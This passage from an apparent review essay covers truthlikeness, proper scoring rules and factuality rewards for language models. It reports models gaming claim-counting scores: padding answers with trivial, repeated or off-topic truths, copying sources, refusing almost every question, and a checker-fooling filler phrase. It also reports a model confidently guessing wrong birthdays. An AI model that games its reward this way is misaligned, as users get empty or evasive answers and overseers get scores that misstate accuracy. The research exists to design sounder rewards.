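Cevolani argues that the author publishes the book because it is the best available approximation to the truth, which it can be even if some of it is false. If the 40 claims cover every question in the domain, their expected truthlikeness on the contrast measure is 0.9 with φ = 1 and 0.7 with φ = 5, compared with 0 for saying nothing.

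Hannes Leitgeb proposes a more cautious solution, in which the author is committed only to the claim that most of the book is true. Cevolani objects that this says far too little. The average measure supports the objection even when the book contains a mistake. Suppose a book makes four basic claims and one of them is false. "At least three of the four are true" is then true, but the possible worlds it allows differ from the actual world on an average of 1.4 of the four claims, while the book is wrong on only one.

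Cevolani accepts that it can be reasonable to believe something almost certainly false, arguing that scientists do this whenever they accept an idealised theory. Many people will resist this idea, but it is less of a problem for a model, because the decision is about what to write, not what to believe, and a preface can warn the reader about errors.

### A fixed threshold for basic claims

Because the contrast measure simply adds up the credits and penalties for basic claims, a model can decide about each one separately. A claim with probability p changes expected truthlikeness by

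(p − φ(1 − p)) / n

which is positive when p is greater than φ/(1 + φ). Cevolani uses this to prove that, among all lists of basic claims, the one with the highest expected truthlikeness contains exactly the claims whose probability is above a fixed threshold. The threshold is φ/(1 + φ) or 0.5, whichever is larger.

The minimum of 0.5 prevents contradictions. If φ were 0.5, the fraction would be 1/3, so without the minimum, both "it is rainy" and "it is dry" would pass when the chance of rain is 40%.

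The threshold doesn't depend on how many questions there are or on what else the answer says. The claims must be logically independent, but they don't have to be probabilistically independent. If one unreliable source supports ten claims, they may all be false together, which makes the result more variable but doesn't change its expected value. Cevolani has no equally simple theorem for claims that aren't basic, but the general rule of choosing the statement with the highest expected truthlikeness still applies.

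Suppose a model faces the prompt with 20 basic questions and has a candidate answer to each. Four candidates have a probability of 0.98, ten have 0.85 and six have 0.6. The best answers are these:

| Penalty weight φ | Threshold | Claims to state | Expected truthlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | all 20 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 14 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.16 |

Even with φ = 5, the best answer has only an 18% chance of being free of errors if the claims are probabilistically independent.

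*Truthlikeness and the Lottery Paradox via the Preface Paradox* (D'Alfonso, 2018) applies Cevolani and Schurz's related solution to a harder case, the lottery paradox. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so the claim that it lost passes any threshold below that. Together, the 1,000 claims imply that nobody won, which is certainly false, but the list still scores 0.994 on the contrast measure with φ = 5. The list also does well on the average measure, because it is wrong about only one ticket, while the worlds allowed by the true statement "exactly one ticket won" are wrong about two on average.

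Unlike the author in the preface case, who cannot remove the errors without knowing where they are, someone describing the lottery can say that one unknown ticket won. A model that left this out to improve its expected truthlikeness would be making a claim it had conclusive evidence against.

### Confidence targets

The same threshold appears in a proposal for testing language models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest adding an instruction to each test question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is

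p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty t/(1 − t) corresponds to φ in the contrast measure, and substituting it into φ/(1 + φ) gives t. The two rules are therefore the same. Cevolani starts with the cost of an error and derives the threshold, while Kalai and colleagues start with the threshold and derive the cost.

A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1, and 0.9 means a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues also mistakenly list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, where their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 0.67.

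Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so the threshold is 0 and a model should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Guessing is a good strategy on a test without penalties, because even a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

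Kalai and colleagues think the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error could do, but that this harm varies too much between uses for such a penalty to be practical. They argue that stating the confidence threshold in the instructions matters more than choosing the perfect one, because a single model could then adjust its answers and do well under every penalty. When the threshold is hidden, a cautious model does well under one penalty and a bold model under another.

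At first, researchers had trouble training a model to do this. Wu and colleagues varied the target during training, but their model's error rate hardly changed with it. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the training algorithm, which compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. This division removes the information about the penalty. If half of the answers are right and half are wrong, for example, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9.

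He and colleagues dropped this division and gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets, so that large penalties wouldn't dominate the training. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, the share of questions their smaller model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

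The shortfall was greatest on factual recall. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of short factual questions, the larger model's accuracy averaged 37 percentage points below the target, even though the targets averaged only 45%. On three mathematics benchmarks, the shortfall was close to zero. A threshold helps only if a model can identify which of its claims are likely to be true, and this model could do that much better in mathematics than in factual recall.

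### The thresholds that other scores imply

Every claim-counting score implies a probability threshold for stating a claim, even if its developers never chose one. We can find it by adding a claim with probability p of being true to an answer whose other claims are already settled.

If S of an answer's T claims are supported and the model adds a claim with probability p of being supported, the expected precision becomes (S + p)/(T + 1). This is higher than the current precision, S/T, only if p is greater than S/T.

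Suppose an answer makes T claims, of which S are supported, and the model could add one more claim that has probability p of being supported. If S is less than K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall, the answer's F1@K is 2S/(T + K). Adding the claim makes the expected score 2(S + p)/(T + 1 + K), which is higher than the current score if p is greater than S/(T + K), or half the current F1@K.

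The table applies these rules to answer A (4 true claims) and answer B (14 true claims and 2 false ones). The GAMUT row treats the 20 questions as equally important checks and is calculated in a similar way. The last row covers a developer who reports only the share of answers that contain an error.

| Score | Threshold for one more claim | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast measure, φ = 1 | φ/(1 + φ) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
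| Contrast measure, φ = 5 | φ/(1 + φ) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Factual precision | current precision | 1 (no gain possible) | 0.875 |
| F1@20 | half the current F1@20 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| GAMUT | about (2 + s)/(3 + s) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Share of answers with any error | 1, or 0 after the first error | 1 | 0 |

In the example with 20 candidate claims, a model can reach the highest possible expected precision, 0.98, by stating a single safe claim. Precision also rewards adding doubtful claims to a poor answer. If only 40% of an answer's claims are true, adding a claim with a 50% chance of being true raises its expected precision.

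F1@K encourages long answers instead. The score can never exceed 1, so its threshold can never exceed 0.5 while an answer has fewer than K supported claims. In the same example, a model would maximise F1@20 by stating all 20 claims, for an expected score of 0.80, and it would gain from any further claim with a probability above 0.40. A model can also gain by contradicting itself. If answer A also said both that someone was born in Paris and that they were not, one of the two claims would have to be true, and F1@20 would rise from 0.33 to 0.38. F1@K has no equivalent of Cevolani's minimum of 0.5, which rules out this kind of answer.

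Once an answer has K supported claims, the threshold for adding another under F1@K jumps to slightly above the answer's current precision. Suppose K is 14 and an answer has 13 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones. The next claim needs a probability above 0.45 of being supported. If it is supported, the claim after it needs a probability above 0.88.

These thresholds all assume yes-or-no verdicts, and giving credit for near misses changes the decision. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that someone was born in 1900 and splits the other 70% equally among the other years from 1896 to 1904. With φ = 1 or more, saying nothing about the year scores better on the contrast measure, because 30% is below the threshold. But "born in 1900" has an expected error of only 1.75 years, while a reader who is told nothing would be off by about 50 years on average if any year from 1800 to 2000 is possible.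 On the average measure, the exact year also scores better than the range "1896 to 1904", which is certainly true but has an expected distance of 2.8 years. The drawback of stating the exact year is that readers cannot tell it is a guess.

### Scores for stated confidence

A model can avoid this problem by stating a probability with each claim. An evaluator then needs a scoring rule, which sets a penalty based on the stated probability and whether the claim is true. A rule is proper if a person who thinks a claim has probability p can't lower their expected penalty by stating a different number. It is strictly proper if stating any other number raises the expected penalty.

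The Brier score is strictly proper. For a stated probability c, the penalty is (1 − c)² when the claim is true and c² when it is false. Suppose a model's evidence makes a claim 70% likely. Stating 70% has an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for stating 100%.

Penalizing the plain gap between c and the truth reverses this result. For a model that is 70% sure, stating 70% now has an expected penalty of 0.42, while stating 100% still has an expected penalty of 0.30, so the model does better by exaggerating. Cevolani and Festa's formula for how close probabilistic theories are to the truth uses this plain gap. It may be a good way to compare two theories, but as a training reward it would encourage false certainty.

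*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains models on a combination of correctness and the Brier score. This reward is closely related to confidence targets. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t, which is the confidence-target reward multiplied by 1 − t. A model with confidence c answers whenever c is above t. Adding up its rewards over every t from 0 to 1 gives c − c²/2 for a correct answer and −c²/2 for a wrong one. Doubling these gives 1 − (1 − c)² and −c², which is 1 point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty. Training on this reward therefore covers every possible penalty weight at once.

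Like a yes-or-no verdict, the Brier score ignores how far a wrong answer is from the truth. For a question with many possible answers, it takes the gap between the probability given to each answer and 1 if that answer is true or 0 if it is false, then adds up the squares of those gaps. Someone who is certain that there are 9 planets gets a penalty of 1 for giving no probability to 8 and another 1 for giving full probability to 9. Someone who is certain that there are 9 billion planets also gets a total of 2.

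### Joyce's defence and Oddie's objection

The philosopher James Joyce defended scores of this kind in 1998. He held that the accuracy of a person's beliefs depends only on how strong they are and which are true, a principle he called Extensionality. On this view, Copernicus, who thought the earth's orbit was a circle, and Kepler, who thought it was an ellipse, were equally wrong about its exact shape. But Kepler's belief supported other beliefs that were true, such as that the earth's distance from the sun varies on average with the seasons. Joyce suggested that Kepler's beliefs would be more accurate overall once we counted all of these.

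Oddie's *What Accuracy Could Not Be* (2019) tests this defence on a weather model with two questions, whether it is hot and whether it is rainy. Suppose it is both. There are 15 possible answers, complete or partial, counting the tautology. Someone who is certain that it is hot and dry is wrong about 8 of them, and so is someone who is certain that it is cold and dry. If every answer counts equally, the first person's beliefs are no more accurate than the second's. The same problem defeated Popper's definition.

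Hilary Greaves and David Wallace suggested giving some propositions more weight than others, which helps. For example, if only the basic claims count, certainty in "hot and dry" gets half the penalty of certainty in "cold and dry". Oddie then proved that no choice of weights can solve the whole problem.

The proof relies on a principle called Weak Proximity. Suppose someone divides their confidence among several worlds. If they moved all of it to whichever of those worlds is closest to the truth, their accuracy should not get worse. The table shows what happens with the Brier score for the two basic claims when it is actually hot and rainy:

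| Beliefs | P(hot) | P(rainy) | Brier penalty | Average number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| certain that it is hot and dry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| half "hot and dry", half "cold and rainy" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a third on each of the three false forecasts | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| certain that it is cold and dry | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Weak Proximity requires the first row to be at least as accurate as the second and third, because "hot and dry" is as close to the truth as any world in either, but the Brier score ranks the first row below both.

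Other proper rules have the same difficulty. Suppose penalties run from 0 to 1 and someone thinks a claim is 50% likely. If they stated certainty, their expected penalty would be one half. A proper rule must not make stating 50% worse than this, and Oddie shows that the penalty for 50% must be below one half. A person who is 50% sure of each of two claims therefore gets a total penalty below 1, while a person who is certain of both and wrong about one gets exactly 1.

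Oddie's full proof covers any weights on the 15 answers, as long as propositions with the same structure get the same weight. It also covers weights that depend on which world is actual, but only with a second principle, Substitution. Under this principle, moving confidence from one world to an unoccupied world equally far from the actual one should make no difference, and moving it to a closer one should help.

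The proof assumes that penalties have an upper limit and that the total is a weighted sum. Removing the limit doesn't help, because rules such as the logarithmic score then give an infinite penalty to anyone who is certain of a falsehood, however close it is to the truth. Oddie doubts that a rule that isn't a sum could satisfy both requirements, but leaves the question open.

### Is Weak Proximity too strong?

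Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, keeps proper rules and rejects Oddie's principle. Suppose a planetary system has 3 planets. One person is certain it has 4, and another gives equal probabilities to 2 and 4. Both put all their confidence in answers that are off by one planet. Under Weak Proximity, the second person cannot be more accurate, but this follows only if closeness and the probability given to the truth are all that matter. Schoenfield thinks it also matters how evenly people spread their confidence over false possibilities.

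Schoenfield proposes a weaker principle. It applies to two worlds where the farther one gets everything wrong that the closer one does and something more. If two people differ only in having swapped their probabilities for these worlds, the one who gives the larger probability to the closer world should count as more accurate. The Brier score for basic claims satisfies this principle. For example, if someone gives 0.2 to "hot and rainy", which is true, 0.5 to "hot and dry", 0.2 to "cold and rainy" and 0.1 to "cold and dry", their penalty is 0.45. Swapping the 0.5 and the 0.1 raises it to 0.85.

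Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, also rejects Weak Proximity and defends the Brier score's result for the third row of the table. A person who is certain that it is hot and dry is fully confident in one falsehood, while a person who divides their confidence among three falsehoods has less in each. This result is harder to accept than Schoenfield's case, because one of the three falsehoods is wrong about everything and the average number of errors is higher. But the person with divided confidence has much less reason to act on any one of those errors.

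Dunn recommends proper rules that give more weight to some propositions, depending on what people want to know. This brings back the problem of choosing a list of claims. Suppose it is rainy and windy, and a forecaster gives that combination a probability of 10% and each of the other three 30%. The forecaster then rules out "neither rain nor wind" and scales up the rest. The probabilities of rain and of wind both rise from 40% to 57%, which is an improvement for someone who cares about those two questions. But the probability that there is either both rain and wind or neither falls from 40% to 14%, so someone who cared mainly about whether they go together would conclude that the forecast had got worse.

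The debate continues. Mărginean (2026), in *Epistemic Vindication, Truthlikeness and Credence*, also defends combining truthlikeness with the Brier score against Oddie's objection.

### A proper score that responds to distance

When the possible answers have a natural order, as dates and quantities do, evaluators can use the ranked probability score, which is common in weather forecasting. It replaces the question "what is the number?" with a series of yes-or-no questions: is it at most 1, at most 2, at most 3, and so on? The penalty is the sum of the Brier penalties for these questions:

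RPS = Σₖ (stated probability that the number is at most k − truth value)²

The truth value is 1 if the number is at most k and 0 otherwise. Each term is lowest in expectation when the stated probability matches the evidence, so the whole score is strictly proper. The score also depends on how far the answer is from the truth. If there are 8 planets, a model that is certain of 9 is wrong on only one of the questions and gets a penalty of 1. A model that is certain of 20 gets a penalty of 12, and one that is certain of 9 billion gets a penalty of almost 9 billion.

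The table compares the two scores for Schoenfield's system, which has 3 planets out of a possible 1 to 5:

| Stated beliefs | Average distance | Brier score | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| certain of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| certain of 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| certain of 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| half on 2, half on 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| half on 2, half on 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| half on 4, half on 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

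For people who are certain of one number, the ranked probability score is the distance between that number and the truth. More generally, moving confidence to a closer number on the same side of the truth always improves the score. For example, if the truth is 4 or less, moving confidence from 5 to 4 makes the stated probability for "at most 4" more accurate and changes nothing else. Schoenfield's swapping principle therefore also holds if we treat yes-or-no questions like "is it at most 4?" as the basic ones. One number then gets all the same questions wrong as another, plus at least one more, exactly when it is farther from the truth on the same side.

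But the score violates Weak Proximity. Splitting confidence evenly between 2 and 5 gives a penalty of 0.75, and moving all of it to 2, which is closer to the truth, raises the penalty to 1. The score also violates Substitution when confidence moves from one side of the truth to the other. Splitting confidence evenly between 1 and 5 gives a penalty of 1, but replacing the 5 with 2, which is closer, raises it to 1.25 because both answers are now on the same side of the truth.

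Breaking these principles seems worthwhile when training a model to state its confidence. Suppose the evidence gives a 60% chance of 2 planets and a 40% chance of 4. If the penalty were the average distance from the truth, which satisfies both of Oddie's principles, the expected penalty would be 0.96 for stating those probabilities and 0.80 for stating certainty in 2, so the model would score better by overstating its confidence. With the ranked probability score, the expected penalty is 0.48 for stating those probabilities and 0.80 for stating certainty in 2.

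## Can a model raise its score without getting closer to the truth?

The thresholds for stating a claim depend on the assumption that every claim a model might add answers one of the user's questions. A model trained on a claim-counting score can also raise its score by stating truths that nobody would doubt, rewording a truth it has already stated, switching to a subject on which it is more accurate, or making almost no claims.

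Each of these breaks a condition of sound counting. Reworded claims aren't independent of one another. Trivial claims ("Joe Biden is a human") and irrelevant ones don't answer any question on a shared list, so they earn credit only when the evaluator has no such list. Similarly, short answers gain because factual precision divides by the number of claims in the answer itself, so it scores a one-sentence answer and a full biography on different lists of questions.

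We can try this on answer B, which gets 14 of 20 questions right and 2 wrong. "Padding" in the table means true claims that are trivial, repeated or off-topic.

| Answer | Precision | F1@20 | True minus false claims | Contrast measure on the 20 questions, φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer B | 0.875 | 0.78 | 12 | 0.6 |
| Answer B with 20 claims of padding | 0.94 | 0.97 | 32 | 0.6 |
| Answer B cut to one true claim | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 |
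| 20 true claims about another subject | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0 |

Padding does not affect the last column, which uses the list of questions. The column before it uses the same subtraction without the list, and padding can raise it without limit.

### Trivial and repeated claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, gave padding its first systematic treatment. They wrote a few biographies made up of obvious facts, or of easy facts repeated in different words, and had a language model produce more in the same style. Then they trained two small models on the results. One was GPT-2, a model from 2019 that knows very little about most people. The table gives the scores for biographies in per cent, before and after their program CORE removed the padding:

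| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE | SAFE precision | SAFE precision with CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Mistral-7B, obvious facts | 83.0 | 36.2 | 84.8 | 29.6 |
| Mistral-7B, repeated facts | 78.0 | 21.9 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2 | 0.7 | 70.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4 | 5.4 | 36.0 | 4.4 |

GPT-2 scored higher by writing only obvious things than a much more capable model did with its ordinary answers. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to get at least one fact about a person right before it can repeat it.

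CORE runs between extraction and checking. The user, or a language model, first lists statements that are true of almost any subject of the kind in question, such as "this person exists" and "this person is famous". CORE then gives each extracted claim a weight:

weight = −log(probability of the claim, given those statements)

A claim that follows from the list has a weight near zero, and CORE drops it. From the remaining claims, it selects the set with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. It also requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from the sentences they came from.

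This comes close to restoring basic claims. If all questions are independent yes-or-no questions with even odds, every basic claim has the same weight, and a list's total weight is proportional to the number of claims in it. The weights also prevent a model from raising its score by stating both a claim and its denial, which works under F1@K. Suppose a model writes that a coin landed both heads and tails, and the extractor returns the whole statement and its two halves. The whole statement is so improbable that CORE keeps it and drops the halves, so the precision is 0 instead of 0.5.

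Jiang and colleagues also damaged ordinary answers by making about half of the supported claims false, and then mixed in padding. With enough padding, the damaged answers got a higher FActScore than the originals, but they never got a higher score with CORE.

CORE's score is still a precision, so an answer with one informative true claim scores 1. Facts about the wrong subject can also be highly informative, and removing them requires a separate relevance filter, which CORE offers as an option. Like DecMetrics, CORE compares claims only in pairs, so it would keep all three claims if an answer gave a birth year, a death year and an age at death.

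Padding can raise a score even when it contains no claim. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six programs that measure whether a summary is consistent with its source. They looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and chose the fragment "the document discusses". On four of the programs, fixed phrases like this one scored over 0.2 higher on their own than the real summaries did. Appending them to a summary added 0.1 to 0.15 to its score, about as much as correcting its factual errors. In one example they selected, the program MiniCheck scored a claim about water's "structural memory" at 0.005 without the fragment and 0.49 with it.

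This breaks the condition that verdicts be reliable. Claim-counting programs are less vulnerable because a good extractor discards such phrases, but some of these programs use MiniCheck to give the verdicts. The phrases had little effect on GPT-4o-mini when it was prompted to judge consistency.

### Training on precision

These tests show that padding is possible. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model learned to do it without being taught. In an early experiment, they asked their model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, that few details were available, and that it could say more about immigration law. It then gave a long series of correct facts about that subject.

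Their final reward has three terms, for precision, detail and relevance:

reward = S / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μJ

S is the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims, as before. J is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights λ and μ and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o rated the trained model above the untrained one.

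| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| all three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| all three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

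Rewarding precision alone raised precision by almost 25 points, but the answers won only 43.5% of comparisons. The number of supported claims also rose, so the answers didn't lose because they said less. The 1 in the denominator may have helped increase that number, because it works like one extra false claim and so lowers the scores of short answers the most. With it, answer A (4 true claims out of 4) scores 4/5 = 0.80 and answer B (14 out of 16) scores 14/17 = 0.82. On plain precision, A scores higher, at 1.00 to B's 0.88.

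Adding the reward for detail made the answers less relevant. It improved both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found many general truths with little bearing on the question.

The contrast measure wouldn't have caught this without a list of questions. If we treat unsupported claims as false and calculate S − φF from the averages, the reward with the lowest win rate scores best for every φ from 1 to 20. The relevance term did help, and Chen and colleagues recommend the version with precision and relevance as their main model. But no humans checked these results, and a small model judged relevance during training.

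### Five methods on a common test

Amatya and colleagues included this method in their comparison under the name FactGRPO. They first reran each of the five methods in something close to its original setup:

| Method | What the training rewards | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | higher precision, in pairs of answers | precision on biographies rose by 2.6 points (5.6 published), but the claim of no loss in helpfulness failed |
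| FactAlign | answers with an above-average F1@100, and supported sentences | the released model gained 2.7 points, but a retrained one lost 2.6 |
| KnowRL | correct answers and, to a lesser degree, refusals | the published rise in accuracy reappeared, but with far more refusals |
| FactGRPO | precision and relevance | precision rose by 1 to 3 points, and the number of supported claims fell |
| FAITH | answers that fit an estimate of what the model knows | small gains on two of four datasets, and almost no refusals |

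They then trained the same Llama model with each of the five methods. On the common test of two long-answer and two short-answer benchmarks, they found only two significant gains over the untrained model. FAITH raised precision on biographies after they filtered out irrelevant claims. However, its average biography was three words long, compared with 274 for the untrained model, and its F1@20 was 0.04, compared with 0.37. FactGRPO raised F1@20 on biographies by 0.017, also after filtering, but this gain was no longer significant when they set K to 23.

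These results are limited evidence against the full methods because Amatya and colleagues trained each method once on the common model, with small add-on weights. FactGRPO got about a tenth of its published training, so the results neither confirm nor refute the 23-point gain that Chen and colleagues reported. The retrained FactAlign also lacked part of its training data.

They found that FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of filler claims in a biography, which are claims that are supported but irrelevant. This finding concerns the reward itself and depends less on the length of training. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, an early version of the model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 for precision and 0 for relevance, which can add at most 0.1 to the reward.

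A relevance bonus of 0.1 can still matter, because the training algorithm compares several answers to the same prompt. If their precision is similar, the bonus determines which one it reinforces. But when the prompt is about an obscure person, a real attempt to answer may get only a third of its claims right, and the lecture on garden design then scores much higher. This may explain why the relevance term worked on average for Chen and colleagues but didn't prevent cases like this one.

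The short rerun doesn't show that training increased filler. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained some, and the share ranged from 36% to 46% across the methods that answer at length. Two of the researchers also checked the relevance labels on 300 claims. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones. The 4 to 15 points of precision lost to filtering are therefore an upper estimate of the inflation.

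### Copying, shrinking and refusing

A model that answers from retrieved documents can also raise its score by copying them. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded such models for the share of their sentences that the documents support. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that each have several expected short answers. An "empty" sentence is one that the checker accepts based on the question alone, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

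| Training | Reward | Copied text (%) | Words | Empty sentences (%) | Refusals (%) | Expected answers found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87.1 | 38.8 | 74 | 21.5 | 6.1 | 45.5 |
| supported share only | 98.9 | 72.8 | 14 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
| with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2 | 60 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 41.8 |
| with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8 | 37 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 20.2 |

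The reward rose every time, but the answers contained less of what the questions asked for. Each penalty reduced one shortcut and made another more common. These results are a reason for caution about *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), which describes a reward of 1 if the evidence supports everything in an answer and 0 otherwise. A refusal is safe under this reward, while a long answer is unlikely to be free of errors even if each of its claims is probable, as in the preface paradox. The method relies on a penalty for drifting to keep the model answering, but in Pham and colleagues' experiment, refusals more than doubled despite a similar penalty.

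To fix this, Pham and colleagues give a sentence credit only if the model didn't copy it, the question alone doesn't support it and the documents do. They also change the training algorithm, which usually makes all the sentences in an answer more likely or all of them less likely, depending on the reward for the whole answer. Among the sentences it adjusted, the usual algorithm reinforced 76% of the well-supported original ones, but also 72% of the copied ones and 59% of the empty ones. The new version compares each sentence with all the sentences in eight answers to the same question, so an empty sentence gets no credit for the good sentences around it.

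They tested the remedy with four models on five datasets. The error rate of sentences the models wrote themselves fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported sentences rose by a median of 46%. Human annotators found 24.8% of one trained model's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. Two problems remain. A close paraphrase of a document counts as original, and the trained models refuse less often even when the documents don't contain the answer.

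A copied sentence that answers the question brings the answer as close to the truth as a reworded one would. The damage in the second row of the table came from the missing content, not from the copying.

### Rewarding coverage as well as precision

Some recent methods therefore reward coverage of a fixed list of claims. For clinical notes, *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) describes a reward that combines precision with recall of a stored list of reference claims. A model can't raise this recall by padding its answer, as it can with the recall term in F1@K.

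*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes an automatic way to make the checklist for open questions. The untrained model answers each question eight times, and a program checks the claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and unimportant ones, become the checklist. Part of the reward depends on the checklist and part on a separate model's estimate of how likely each claim is to be true. The table shows how the balance between these two parts affected a 14-billion-parameter model. The recall and precision figures are from the benchmark LongWiki, and the win rates against the untrained model are from LongFact and Factory.

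| Reward | Recall term (K = 32) | Precision | Win rate, LongFact (%) | Win rate, Factory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.66 | 0.44 | – | – |
| checklist only | 0.68 | 0.42 | 95.0 | 81.5 |
| half checklist, half truth estimate | 0.68 | 0.55 | 94.6 | 65.5 |
| truth estimate only | 0.37 | 0.72 | 36.8 | 15.3 |

Rewarding truth alone produced precise, thin answers that the judge disliked. The judge liked the checklist-only answers best, although they were the least precise, so win rates can't measure truth either. The checklist contains only facts that the untrained model could already state, so a model loses no points for leaving out anything else, however important. The developers chose this deliberately because they wanted the model to express what it had learned and not go beyond it.

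Rewarding coverage alone causes the opposite problem. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to satisfy lists of requirements for medical answers. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the answers became almost four times as long. Precision, the share of sentences that were both necessary and correct, fell from 46.6% to 25.5%. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only 3.1% of the time.

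The FORK reward combines coverage and precision in a harmonic mean. To decide which sentences are necessary, it gives each requirement one unit of credit and splits it equally among the sentences that address it. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter. Sentences whose total credit falls below a threshold count as unnecessary. This approximates independence, because repeating a point doesn't add credit. With FORK, coverage was 32.5%, precision was 53.2% and the win rate was 68%.

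The weak point is the judgement of necessity. When Ryu and colleagues compared their training grader with the majority verdict of three leading models, the correlation was 0.70 for factual correctness and 0.53 for necessity. How the two terms are combined also matters. With a plain average instead of the harmonic mean, coverage reached only 26.2%, because high precision could make up for missing content.

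### What a reward based on truthlikeness would change

Suppose a developer fixes a list of questions for each prompt and rewards the contrast measure. The model then can't raise its score with repetition, trivial truths or facts about immigration law. Shortening an answer doesn't raise its expected score as long as the claims in it are more probable than the threshold φ/(1 + φ). Wording mistakes so that the extractor bundles them doesn't help either. If both of B's errors ended up in one extracted claim, B's factual precision would rise from 0.875 to 0.93, but B would still have two of the listed questions wrong.

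All of this depends on the list, but the list should limit only the credit a model can earn. The score should penalize false claims wherever they occur. Otherwise the model could invent details on matters the list doesn't mention without losing points, as it can under GAMUT's checklists.

Answers could still become tediously long, because padding them with true claims would not change their score. A developer who wants to prevent this would need something like FORK's necessity test. Any phrase that fools the checker would also still fool it.

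The reward could also make a model stop answering questions. KnowRL gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. Compared with refusing, a correct answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 2, which is the contrast measure with φ = 2. Amatya and colleagues tested the released model on 500 short factual questions and found that its accuracy on the questions it answered was 5.7%, up from 2.0% before training. Refusals had risen from 10% to 93%. Correct answers had fallen from 9 to 2 and, by the same figures, wrong answers had fallen from 440 to 33.

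With φ = 2, the total for those answers improves from −871 to −64, so the model did move closer to the truth, even though it had learned nothing. Refusing every question would have scored higher. In four of the reruns, the model was refusing about 97% of questions or more by the end of training. The reward favors this behavior when a model knows few of the answers. A developer who wants useful answers has to give the model more knowledge or access to a search engine, because changing φ only changes the balance between refusals and errors.

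Giving credit for near misses would create the opposite problem by rewarding guesses. Suppose a model has only enough information to place a politician's birth between 1900 and 1960, with every year equally likely. The answer 1930 has less than a 2% chance of being right, but its expected credit is 0.70 under Romero's formula with a scale of 50 years, while saying nothing earns 0. A model trained on this score would learn to state a plausible year for everyone. To prevent that, the developer has to choose the size of error at which a claim scores 0, the same as silence, and give larger errors a negative score.

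## Does a high score show that a model is honest?

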